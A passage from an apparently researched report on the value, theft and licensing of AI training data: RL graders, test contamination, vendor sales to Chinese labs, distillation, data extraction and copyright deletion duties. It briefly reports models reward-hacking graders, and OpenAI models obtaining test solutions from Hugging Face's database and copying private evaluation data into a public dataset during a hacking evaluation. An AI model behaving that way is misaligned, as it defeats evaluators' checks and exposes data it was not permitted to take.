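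A thief who takes a repaired grader avoids the work of finding and fixing these faults. Builders do that work by running strong models against the grader, reading the attempts that scored well and closing each loophole. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". If a builder ran ten attempts per task in each of five rounds, the tests alone would cost $375 per task at Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt, which is within the usual price range for a whole task. At Beam's rough cost, they would come to $17.50, plus the time of the people who read the results.

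Graders can also fail by rejecting good work. Mercor found that its model learned very slowly from tasks in which the grader compared the files before and after an attempt, because of a fault in how the grader extracted the files' contents. Once Mercor switched to a better comparison tool, the model could learn from those tasks. An outsider who saw the poor scores might have concluded that the tasks were too hard.

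The scoring rule can matter as much as the tests. Suppose a model must write a report that meets ten criteria, and it meets each one half the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in about one attempt in 1,000, so under an all-or-nothing rule a group of 64 attempts will usually score nothing. If the grader awards the fraction of criteria met, the average score is 0.5 and the attempts differ enough for the model to learn from them. When Surge AI made this change for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, the share of tasks that produced any reward rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. With partial credit, though, a model may learn to collect the easy points and ignore the rest.

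Free tasks often lack this kind of repair. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes environments, checks that a coding task's tests pass with the reference fix and fail without it. It reports that a surprising fraction of open tasks fail this basic check. Some depend on a network connection or on outputs that have since changed, and a model can solve others without touching the code. Passing the check is also not enough on its own. According to Kourabi and Patel, the automated process behind SWE-rebench yielded 21,336 valid tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes, or roughly one in 21.

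The surrounding software needs repairs too. In Mercor's environments, a tool for editing presentations at first returned nothing even when it had worked, and another tool scrambled tables in PDF files. Mercor also found that its model wasted many steps because software packages were missing. Fixing such problems raised the average score of a smaller Qwen model from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training. A thief who copied an early version of those environments would have copied these faults too.

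Graders are also among the smallest files in an environment. Ten thousand written rubrics of 10 kilobytes each would total 100 megabytes, which takes less than a second to copy at 1 gigabit per second. The simulated companies in Mercor's tasks are much larger because they contain documents and servers. A thief who took only the rubrics would have to rebuild those companies, but would know what good work had to contain.

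Even a well-repaired grader may not suit the thief perfectly. Its makers closed the loopholes that their own models found, and a different model may find others. If the grader relies on a judging model, the right pass mark depends on how strict that model is, so a thief who uses a different judge may have to reset it.

### What the tasks give away

Tasks and their scores also show what the owner is trying to improve. Shao explains that a lab's request for a particular kind of data can signal where it wants to make progress. Labs release such information reluctantly, but vendors need some of it to do their work. "They share what we need to know," Ooak's chief executive said of the labs.

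Developers have changed vendors to protect this information. Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, partly from labs that compete with one another. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several labs largely stopped using it, according to Kourabi and Patel, so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. The labs may also have disliked paying a competitor. Still, replacing an established supplier is costly, so their departure is stronger evidence that they value secrecy than their own statements would be.

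The tasks themselves are much more informative than a request. Halluminate, for instance, tests models on financial work, finds where they fail and builds environments aimed at those failures. In one test, a model had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The models often left out required changes or relied on information that later messages had replaced. A rival that found 5,000 tasks like this in a developer's files, along with the success rate of each version of its model, would know which weakness the developer was working on and how much progress it had made.

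Stolen environments and graders would help some rivals more than others. The industry already expects labs to train models for coding and office work, so a rival would learn little from the general subject of the tasks. The model's success rates on those tasks would be more useful. A rival could use them to decide whether to release its own product sooner, or to avoid an approach that the owner had tried for months without improvement. Much of that advantage ends when the owner releases its model and anyone can test it.

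### Keeping answers away from models and public text

Developers must keep the answers from the model being trained as well as from rivals. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. A task whose solution is online may therefore teach a model with internet access to search for the solution instead of solving the problem.

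The same danger applies to held-out tests, which developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model's real ability. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a security incident in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and did not mention test answers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database in that incident, during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities.

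OpenAI also said in its August account that its models had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Anyone could have downloaded the data while it was public, and copies can remain after a host removes a dataset.

Public answers can enter later training corpora without anyone intending it. A crawler collects a page that contains the test questions and solutions, the page passes the quality filters (it may well look like excellent educational text), and a model trains on it. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can really solve 27.3% of a test and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Its score will be

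27.3% + 10% × (100% − 27.3%) ≈ 34.6%.

That is a false gain of seven points, compared with the eleven points that Mercor's model gained from training on nearly 2,000 tasks. On a test of hacking ability, a false gain like this could lead a developer to think its model is more dangerous than it is, or to stop trusting the test.

Many test makers try to reduce this risk by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the test. A developer can search its corpus for the string and remove any document that contains it. Researchers can also check a trained model for contamination by giving it the first half of the string and seeing whether it completes the rest. If the string is long enough, guessing the rest is practically impossible, so a correct completion means that the model trained on some document containing the string. However, that document might only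 discuss the string and contain none of the test's answers.

Unlike the canary tokens in the Dragos experiment, a canary string sends no alert. It protects a test only if other developers search for it and remove the files that contain it. Someone who discusses a solution on a forum will probably leave the string out, and a translation or paraphrase can lose it too. A thief can delete it from every file with one command. Canary strings therefore help honest developers avoid training on a test by accident, but they do not stop a rival that wants to train on it.

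A rival could use a stolen test to inflate its model's score, then advertise that score. Customers might discover the deception once they tried the model on their own work, but by then the rival might have won contracts or investment. Training on a few hundred test tasks could also bring some real improvement, though far less than training on a large collection would.

Complete secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a score, because they have never seen the test. Mercor deals with this by publishing the 480 tasks of its benchmark, with all their files, while keeping the 1,928 training tasks separate and private. Anyone can inspect the published benchmark but also train on it, so its scores become less trustworthy as copies spread.

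If a private test of that size leaked, writing 480 new tasks at the usual prices would cost between $96,000 and $960,000. The owner would also have to run its older models on the new test. Until it did, it could not tell how much of a new model's higher score came from better training and how much from different questions.

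## Can a rival get the same value without stealing?

Much training material has a fairly cheap, lawful substitute, which limits what a thief would save. A rival can buy from the same vendors, train on the answers of a competitor's model, extract training examples from a model with public weights, or build tasks itself.

### Buying from the same vendors

A rival can buy substitutes from data vendors for nearly everything except the pretraining corpus and its recipe. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to EconoTimes, this third-hand figure came from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

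Known sales by individual vendors account for only a small part of that total. *The $500M Side Door* (2026), the Roko's Basilisk newsletter's account of the Forbes article, reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and that AfterQuery, another American vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, so 2% of a typical quarter's revenue is about $6 million, or $25 million a year. Together, the two vendors account for about $75 million. Surge AI, Turing and others would have to supply the remaining $425 million, which is possible but unconfirmed.

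Two later reports point to lower numbers. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation on a Chinese business news site, puts China's total budget for core high-end training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, very roughly $150 million to $300 million. That figure may cover a narrower category than Forbes's did. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of further Forbes reporting, Mercor's chief executive confirmed in December that the company had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

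The $500 million total that Forbes reported averages $83 million per lab, about a twelfth of the roughly $1 billion a year that each leading developer spends on annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). Even if the true total is half of what Forbes reported, the average lab's share would pay for 20,000 tasks at $2,000 each, twice as many as the thief in the earlier example stole.

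In November, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes points out that the evidence varied by company and that the list does not establish that all nine sold RL environments. ChinaTalk did review data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Nobody outside those companies can check how much the environments helped, because that would mean training the same models again without them.

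The trade is likely to grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A rival can come closer to buying what it would otherwise steal when vendors sell the same data to more than one customer, and some do. Forbes described standard datasets that vendors offer to several buyers, and Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, lists ready-made datasets among Surge AI's products. In other cases, according to Roko's Basilisk, vendors develop a production process on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use it to make a new standard package for everyone else. The buyer gets none of OpenAI's files, but it does get grading rules shaped by OpenAI's standards. Many of the small environment startups, however, sell under exclusive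 contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. No public source shows how common each arrangement is.

A Chinese lab can therefore buy good tasks for coding or office work, but not a competitor's training logs or the tasks that competitor made in-house or holds exclusively. It could try to acquire a vendor instead, and Hovde warns that foreign investment in American annotation companies might give competitors access to valuable data.

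### Training on a rival's answers

A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes its own "student" model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that describe the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a 2026 project, researchers at the same university and at Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

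Model output costs far less than human work. At $15 per million tokens, a 10,000-token worked solution costs 15 cents, while two hours of a specialist's time would cost a developer $260 to $300.

American developers have reported distillation on a much larger scale than in these academic projects. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32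 billion tokens and cost about $480,000 at the same price.

The three companies' requests also show how distillation can replace more than demonstrations. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This would get around the common practice of hiding a model's full reasoning from customers, though the reconstructed steps may not match those the model used.

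| Asset | What a teacher model can supply | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Worked answers of the teacher's quality | Solutions to problems the teacher cannot solve |
| Preference data | The teacher's choice between two answers | The human judgements and the annotators' instructions |
| Graders | Scores from the teacher acting as judge | Hidden tests, and repairs made after models cheated |
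| Environments | Examples of actions, if the rival has an environment of its own | The owner's simulated software and its tasks |
| Pretraining corpus | Synthetic or rewritten text | Most of the original text, and the recipe |

Graders are the hardest part for a rival to reproduce from a model's outputs. Suppose a developer has spent months repairing the tests for a simulated accounting system. The finished model has learned from those tests but doesn't contain a copy of them. A rival can collect 10,000 of the model's correct ledgers and train its own model to produce similar ones. To improve further, the rival's model would have to attempt new problems and receive reliable scores, and a general-purpose model acting as judge may miss the errors that the repaired tests would catch.

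People with direct knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

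ByteDance's founder has reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models since 2023, and smaller Chinese labs have overtaken its best models, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026). This fits the American view, but it is weak evidence because ByteDance differs from those labs in many other ways and outsiders cannot tell whether its staff obeyed the ban.

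### Restrictions on distillation

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it may break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission. These terms bind only customers who agree to them, and the developer must identify the customer to enforce them.

That is hard when customers buy through someone else. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had been supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. OpenAI said that it had since suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* draws on ChinaTalk's reporting to describe unofficial middlemen who resell access to American models, some of it through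 hijacked identities. Much of that reporting rests on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Resellers like those Dragos caught reading prompts could also collect the answers and sell them as training data, without the final buyer ever contacting OpenAI or Anthropic.

The American government has mostly responded with warnings. In an April 2026 memo, the White House called industrial-scale distillation an adversarial threat and promised to help companies defend against it. According to White's *Eight Days in China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial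 scale.

SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications. The review found that several institutions linked to China's military had collected the outputs of American models.

A developer could completely prevent distillation only by not selling access to its model. Rate limits, identity checks and hidden reasoning make distillation slower and more expensive, but a rival can still train a student model on the good answers that paying customers need.

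### Getting training examples out of a released model

Models memorise some of the text they train on. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, mostly by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They confirmed the passages by finding them in public web data, so a rival would have gained little from that text.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the more valuable examples from later training stages. Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker begins. The researchers gave a model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then made up a question and answered it. They used models with published training data, including one from the Olmo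 2 family, so they could compare the output with that data.

Exact matching is a poor way to make this comparison. Suppose a training example asks how fast a train travels if it covers 120 kilometres in two hours, and the model writes the same problem about a bus that covers 150 kilometres in three. The two share few long runs of words but teach the same thing. Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is

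similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which gives 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as their meanings diverge. By the researchers' conservative estimate, approximate string matching would have found only about a tenth as much extractable data. They then trained a base model (one that had only been through pretraining) on the extracted examples, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

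The method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning. This is more surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and does not train it to reproduce the questions.

A close match in meaning between a model's output and a training record does not prove that the model memorised the record. A model that has seen thousands of speed problems could write a new one that resembles an old one. The difference hardly matters to a rival, who can train on either problem, but it is very important when determining whether the model has revealed a specific customer's conversation.

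Repeated sampling also brings diminishing returns. If a fine-tuning set has *N* examples, and each of *k* samples reproduces one of them at random, the expected number of different examples recovered is about

*N* × (1 − e^(−*k*/*N*)).

If each sample from a model reproduced a random example from a training set of one million, 100,000 samples would recover about 95,000 different examples, a million would recover about 632,000, and three million would recover about 950,000. Real models yield fewer because they reproduce some examples often and others never, and many samples don't match any training example.

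Extraction can replace part of a demonstration dataset and some of the questions in an RL task set. It cannot recover the hidden tests used to score answers, and it does not reveal which answers annotators rejected. It is also hard to use on closed models, because a commercial chat service normally inserts the turn markers itself, so a customer cannot submit the empty turn that extraction relies on.

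The experiments mean that developers who publish weights are also publishing some of their fine-tuning data, whether they want to or not. Someone who steals closed weights could run the model, and could also use it to generate a rough copy of the fine-tuning set and train a different model on that copy. Barbero and colleagues add that distillation may work partly this way, since a student model that trains on a teacher's outputs is indirectly training on the teacher's data.

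### Building tasks from public code and with AI

A rival with competent engineers can make many tasks itself. Public collections such as *SWE-rebench V2* offer tens of thousands more, and Prime Intellect runs an Environments Hub where developers share RL environments. But open tasks can be faulty even after people have checked them. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of human-checked coding problems, after an audit of 138 of them found real faults in 59.4%. OpenAI had focused the audit on problems that models often failed, so the faulty share of the whole set is probably lower.

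Software can also create bugs in working code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which does this in four ways. A language model can insert subtle errors into a function or undo a real improvement from the project's history. A simple program can make mechanical changes, such as deleting a loop, and the system can combine several small bugs into one larger task. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one of the project's existing tests fail. Those tests then serve as the grader, and the original code as the solution, so nobody has to write either.

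DeepSeek has gone further and generated whole environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model of that name, lists the tasks used to train it as an agent:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | AI-generated |
| General tool use | 4,417 | AI-generated | AI-generated |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |

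AI wrote the prompts for about 64% of these 85,267 tasks. For the general tasks, an AI agent gathered information on a subject such as travel and put it in a database. It wrote tools for using the database, then a simple task, a program that solved the task with those tools, and another program that checked the answer. It then made the task harder in stages, adding tools when the existing ones weren't enough. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

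The generated tasks were challenging for existing models. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek's previous experimental model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%. Training on the generated tasks also improved the new model's performance on outside tests of tool use, while training only on coding and search did not.

Moonshot used a similar approach to produce demonstrations. Its *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes AI agents completing simulated tasks with more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 invented ones, while another model judged their work.

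These methods suit work that a program can check, such as whether a travel plan stays within budget. A legal memo is harder to check because it can satisfy every formal rule and still give terrible advice, and a model that writes the task, the solution and the grader may make the same mistake in all three. For work that is hard to check, a rival still needs to hire experts or buy what they have made. Generation also takes computing power, which is a serious constraint for a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips.

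### The proposal to restrict sales to China

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Dagher (2026) argues that the United States should stop its vendors from selling training data to Chinese AI developers. Dagher's first premise is that this data is scarce. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on it and pay extra to keep it from others. Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market by one industry count, and the vendors' accumulated know-how makes it hard for customers to switch. China had "almost no data industry" comparable to America's when the researcher Nathan Lambert visited its labs in spring 2026.

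Dagher thinks the president could act without a new law from Congress. An existing Justice Department rule limits bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China, but it doesn't cover data unrelated to an individual, so most training tasks are exempt. The president could issue a new executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows restrictions on foreign transactions in an emergency. The order would extend the same system to "covered AI development services", such as expert reasoning examples and RL environments. It would ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who owned the customer and what the data would train.

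The rule would cover data made as a service to a customer's specification, but not openly published datasets. Dagher excludes published datasets because IEEPA exempts "informational materials" and the First Amendment protects publication. But the rule may miss the standard datasets Forbes describes, which are sold to several buyers and are neither made to one customer's specification nor open to the public. Chinese labs could then keep buying one of the products they reportedly want most. Covering these datasets would make the rule look more like a restriction on selling information, and it might be easier to challenge in court.

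#### Chinese suppliers

A ban would do little if Chinese labs could buy the same material at home, and domestic suppliers have grown quickly since Lambert's visit. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was discussing a funding round of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba, Tencent and Sequoia China as likely investors. Its founder worked on model training and training data on Alibaba's Qwen team. Such suppliers now sell tasks, environments and graders as well as labels. They charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of real user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a complete piece of work across several tools.

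Data from Chinese suppliers can be poor. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the records were carefully labeled, and the rest were padding. Chinese developers now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. This testing should improve the suppliers that remain, and they would gain customers if Chinese developers lost access to American vendors. A ban on American sales might therefore work best in its first year or two and leave behind a stronger Chinese industry.

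Companies in other countries could fill part of the gap. Appen, an Australian data-labelling company, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information.

#### Lost revenue

Losing these sales would directly cost Mercor little, at most 2% of its revenue, but for AfterQuery $50 million could be a large part of the business. Roko's Basilisk argues that the vendors depend on these sales more than the totals suggest, because most of their revenue goes straight to contractors and their best margins come from reselling finished datasets. Restraint by one company has not changed the market. Scale AI turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, and its competitors kept selling.

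Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes he thinks restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. The harm would probably come through vendors, which would have fewer customers and so would have to charge each one more or stop making standard datasets. This seems plausible for small vendors, but a rule aimed at listed Chinese companies would still let American open-source developers buy data.

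A narrower measure would use government contracts as leverage. In *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, King (2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that companies should not work for the US government while helping a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" build better AI. The measure would affect a vendor such as Surge AI, which has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers, but a vendor without government work could ignore it.

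#### Enforcement

Dagher expects enforcement to be easier than for chatbots, because a data vendor has a handful of large customers instead of millions of small ones. The vendors also employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report a violation, since whistleblowers could collect 10% to 30% of penalties. Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China and compares this with chip smuggling, which succeeds fairly often but still raises costs for Chinese buyers.

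Data is harder to control than chips in one respect, because a single copy of a dataset can supply every lab in China, while a smuggler has to obtain every chip a customer wants. A million preference comparisons take 80 seconds to send. Subsidiaries in Singapore and new companies with hidden owners could place orders that look ordinary, and contractors in other countries could sell their expertise directly. Customer checks would work better for long custom projects, because a vendor who talks to the buyer's researchers every week would probably learn who they were.

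A ban would probably delay Chinese labs that rely on American experts for hard professional tasks, but have little effect on those that generate their own coding tasks. China may be moving towards its own controls. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad.

### What remains worth stealing

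A rival with money and a good model of its own has little reason to steal ordinary coding tasks, general preference data or demonstrations that a public model could write. It would gain much more from stealing records that aren't for sale and can't be recovered from a model's answers. These include the results of a competitor's data experiments, the success rates of its unreleased models, and the changes its engineers made to graders after catching models cheating. Exclusive tasks in fields such as medicine or finance are also hard to replace, as is licensed or private text that crawlers can't reach.

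More things are worth stealing for a rival that cannot buy them. Reputable vendors may refuse to deal with a company on a sanctions list, a military laboratory or a criminal group, and AI developers may close their accounts. Such a rival might then find it worth stealing ordinary professional tasks that a competitor in California could order for $2,000 each.

Export restrictions would put more companies in this position. If American vendors stopped selling to Chinese labs, those labs would have to pay more for replacements for the American data, and stolen copies would become more valuable to them by the same amount. The vendors would still hold the data, often with weaker security than the AI developers they supply. A government that bans the sales would therefore also need to make sure the vendors can withstand more determined thieves.

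## What do content licences and copyright disputes require?

Some training material needs strong protection even though a rival would gain little by stealing it. If a developer licenses twenty years of articles from a newspaper, for example, a competitor could buy its own licence or read many of the same articles on the newspaper's website. The newspaper could lose much more than the thief gains, because if copies circulate freely, other developers have less reason to pay for the archive, and so do the libraries and companies that subscribe to it. If the developer had promised to keep the files confidential, it might also owe the newspaper damages and lose access to the rest of the archive.

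### Terms in published agreements

Most details of these contracts are private. The timeline *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists Hearst's deal with OpenAI and Reuters's deal with Meta as undisclosed. Oxford University Press confirmed that it was working with language model developers but gave no other details.

Some suppliers publish standard terms. The data vendor Defined.ai publishes its *Data License Agreement* online, Microsoft offers a template for sharing training data, and NVIDIA publishes an agreement for its model-training datasets. Other terms become public through lawsuits. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) quotes a 2021 licence between two legal-research companies, Fastcase and Alexi.

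| Subject | Term | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Only to train the AI model | Microsoft's template |
| Permitted use | "Internal research purposes", and nothing commercial or competitive with the supplier | Fastcase's licence to Alexi |
| Onward sharing | No sublicensing and no disclosure | Defined.ai's licence |
| Deletion | All training data, when the agreement ends or after an agreed period, except where the law requires a copy | Microsoft's template |
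| Deletion | All copies within 14 days of a termination on notice, except archival copies kept for compliance | NVIDIA's agreement |

If a licence limits how data may be used, transferring the data within a company can breach it. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used a database licensed for internal research to train and run a commercial product that competed with Fastcase's own. If the allegation is true, Alexi could have broken the contract without any files leaving the company. A developer with licences like this has to control access by project, since an employee may have the right to use the text for one model but not for another.

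Deletion deadlines can also be short. Either side can end NVIDIA's agreement on 30 days' notice, and the developer then has 14 days to destroy its copies. That gives it 44 days from receiving notice to find and destroy them all.

Terms on storage, security audits and breach notices are harder to find in public. Tempus AI's *Master Services Agreement* (2021) with the drug company AstraZeneca, which Tempus filed with the US securities regulator, has separate sections on licensed data, privacy and cybersecurity. Tempus removed passages from the public copy because it thought disclosing them would probably harm its business. A news licence might name the approved storage systems, let the publisher send auditors, and set a deadline for reporting a breach. Outsiders can't tell how many AI developers have accepted such terms or how strict the terms are.

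### Deleting text after mixing and training

Besides the raw, cleaned and packed copies of a licensed article, a developer may have backups, samples that it sent to annotators, and questions and answers that another model wrote from the article.

Packing spreads a small source very widely. Suppose every document is 1,000 tokens long, so that a 16,000-token sequence like Beam's holds 16 documents in random order, and 2% of the documents come from a licensed source. The share of sequences that contain at least one licensed document is

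1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁶ ≈ 28%.

A developer that has to remove 2% of its corpus may therefore have to edit more than a quarter of its packed files. If it labelled every stretch of text by source, as Reflection did, software can find the licensed stretches and blank them out. Without labels, the developer has to search for the articles' wording, which will miss most of the rewritten text.

Duplicates complicate deletion when a licence ends. A licensed article often appears in a public web crawl too, and deduplication software keeps only one copy. If the software kept the publisher's copy, deleting it leaves the developer without the article, even if the developer could lawfully have kept the crawled page. If it kept the crawled page, a search for the publisher's files will miss the article. A useful record lists every source in which a document appeared, including those whose copies the software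 discarded.

Deleting files doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from them. The certain way to remove it is to retrain without the text, which for a model like Beam would mean repeating about 24,600 processor-weeks of pretraining. Microsoft's template avoids this by requiring the developer to delete the data and release the finished model publicly under an open-source licence. Microsoft explains in its comments on the template that the release gives suppliers a reason to share data, because the wider community benefits. Few commercial publishers would want that arrangement, but their licences still need to cover what happens to trained models, or the two sides may end up arguing about it in court.

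Records of origin are therefore a security control as well as a legal convenience. A developer can use them to restrict licensed text to permitted projects, delete it on time and work out whom to warn after a theft. If someone copies three terabytes of mixed text, the developer will probably miss a two-day deadline for notifying each affected publisher unless it already knows whose articles were in the files.

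### The terms of Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-documented duty to destroy training material comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to the National Law Review, the court ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan printed books it had bought and keep the scans in a research library. The court rejected Anthropic's defence for downloading the pirated books and keeping them in a general-purpose library.

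Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works before costs. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires it to destroy the original downloads and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies", and to certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic may keep its scans of purchased books and all copies made from those scans.

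Anthropic could have the same novel from both sources, with practically identical text. It must destroy one copy and may keep the other. It can tell them apart only from a record of where each file came from, because a search for the novel's sentences would find both.

Overlooking a copy of the datasets could be expensive for Anthropic, because the settlement only covers conduct up to 25 August 2025 and the authors can still sue over later use. IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* quotes the head of the Authors Guild as saying that Anthropic had to delete the datasets "so they're not mistakenly used again."

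The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, which put the deadline for destruction at 19 August unless Anthropic had to keep the files as evidence. Some authors had asked for more, including the deletion of AI models. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic had also stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. The case therefore gives little guidance on what a developer must do with a released model that was trained on unlawful copies.

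### Destroying copies and preserving evidence

A company that expects a lawsuit normally has to suspend routine deletion and keep relevant documents, which is called a litigation hold. This can conflict with a licence or settlement that requires deletion, so the Bartz settlement lets existing preservation duties override its 30-day deletion deadline.

The conflict between destroying infringing material and preserving it as evidence can last for years. Writers opted 1,802 works out of the Bartz settlement in time, and some have brought their own cases. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* describes a case brought by Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, who wants the court to order the infringing material destroyed. Anthropic may have to preserve that material until the case ends, because it may be evidence for Gilbert's claim.

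OpenAI's experience shows the risk of deleting training data early. According to ArcaMax, a news site, OpenAI deleted two collections called Books1 and Books2 in 2022, about a year before authors began to sue. The collections are thought to have contained more than 100,000 books. OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason, then argued that attorney-client privilege protected its reasons. It has said that these are the only training datasets it has deleted, which made the authors want to know why.

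In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege and that the deletion could be evidence of wilful infringement. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, contrasted this with Bartz, where the judge had objected to Anthropic keeping a permanent library. The post concluded that developers can be faulted whether they delete material or keep it.

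District Judge Sidney Stein reversed the privilege ruling in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege". OpenAI had also said it would not use a good-faith belief that its conduct was legal as a defence. The reversal protects the lawyers' discussions, but the authors suing OpenAI still know that it deleted the books. These authors planned a separate motion over the destruction of book data, according to a July 2026 filing by news publishers in the same group of cases.

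The blog's complaint is partly fair, but a developer can work around the problem. It can remove disputed files from every system used for training, seal one copy for the lawyers, log each time anyone opens it, and destroy it when the last legal hold ends. This would satisfy the exceptions in the Bartz settlement and Microsoft's template. However, the developer must still guard a collection that nobody may train on, possibly for years. Courts can also extend the duty to new material. OpenAI had to keep preserving new chat logs until the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that requirement.

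### How opponents inspect a corpus

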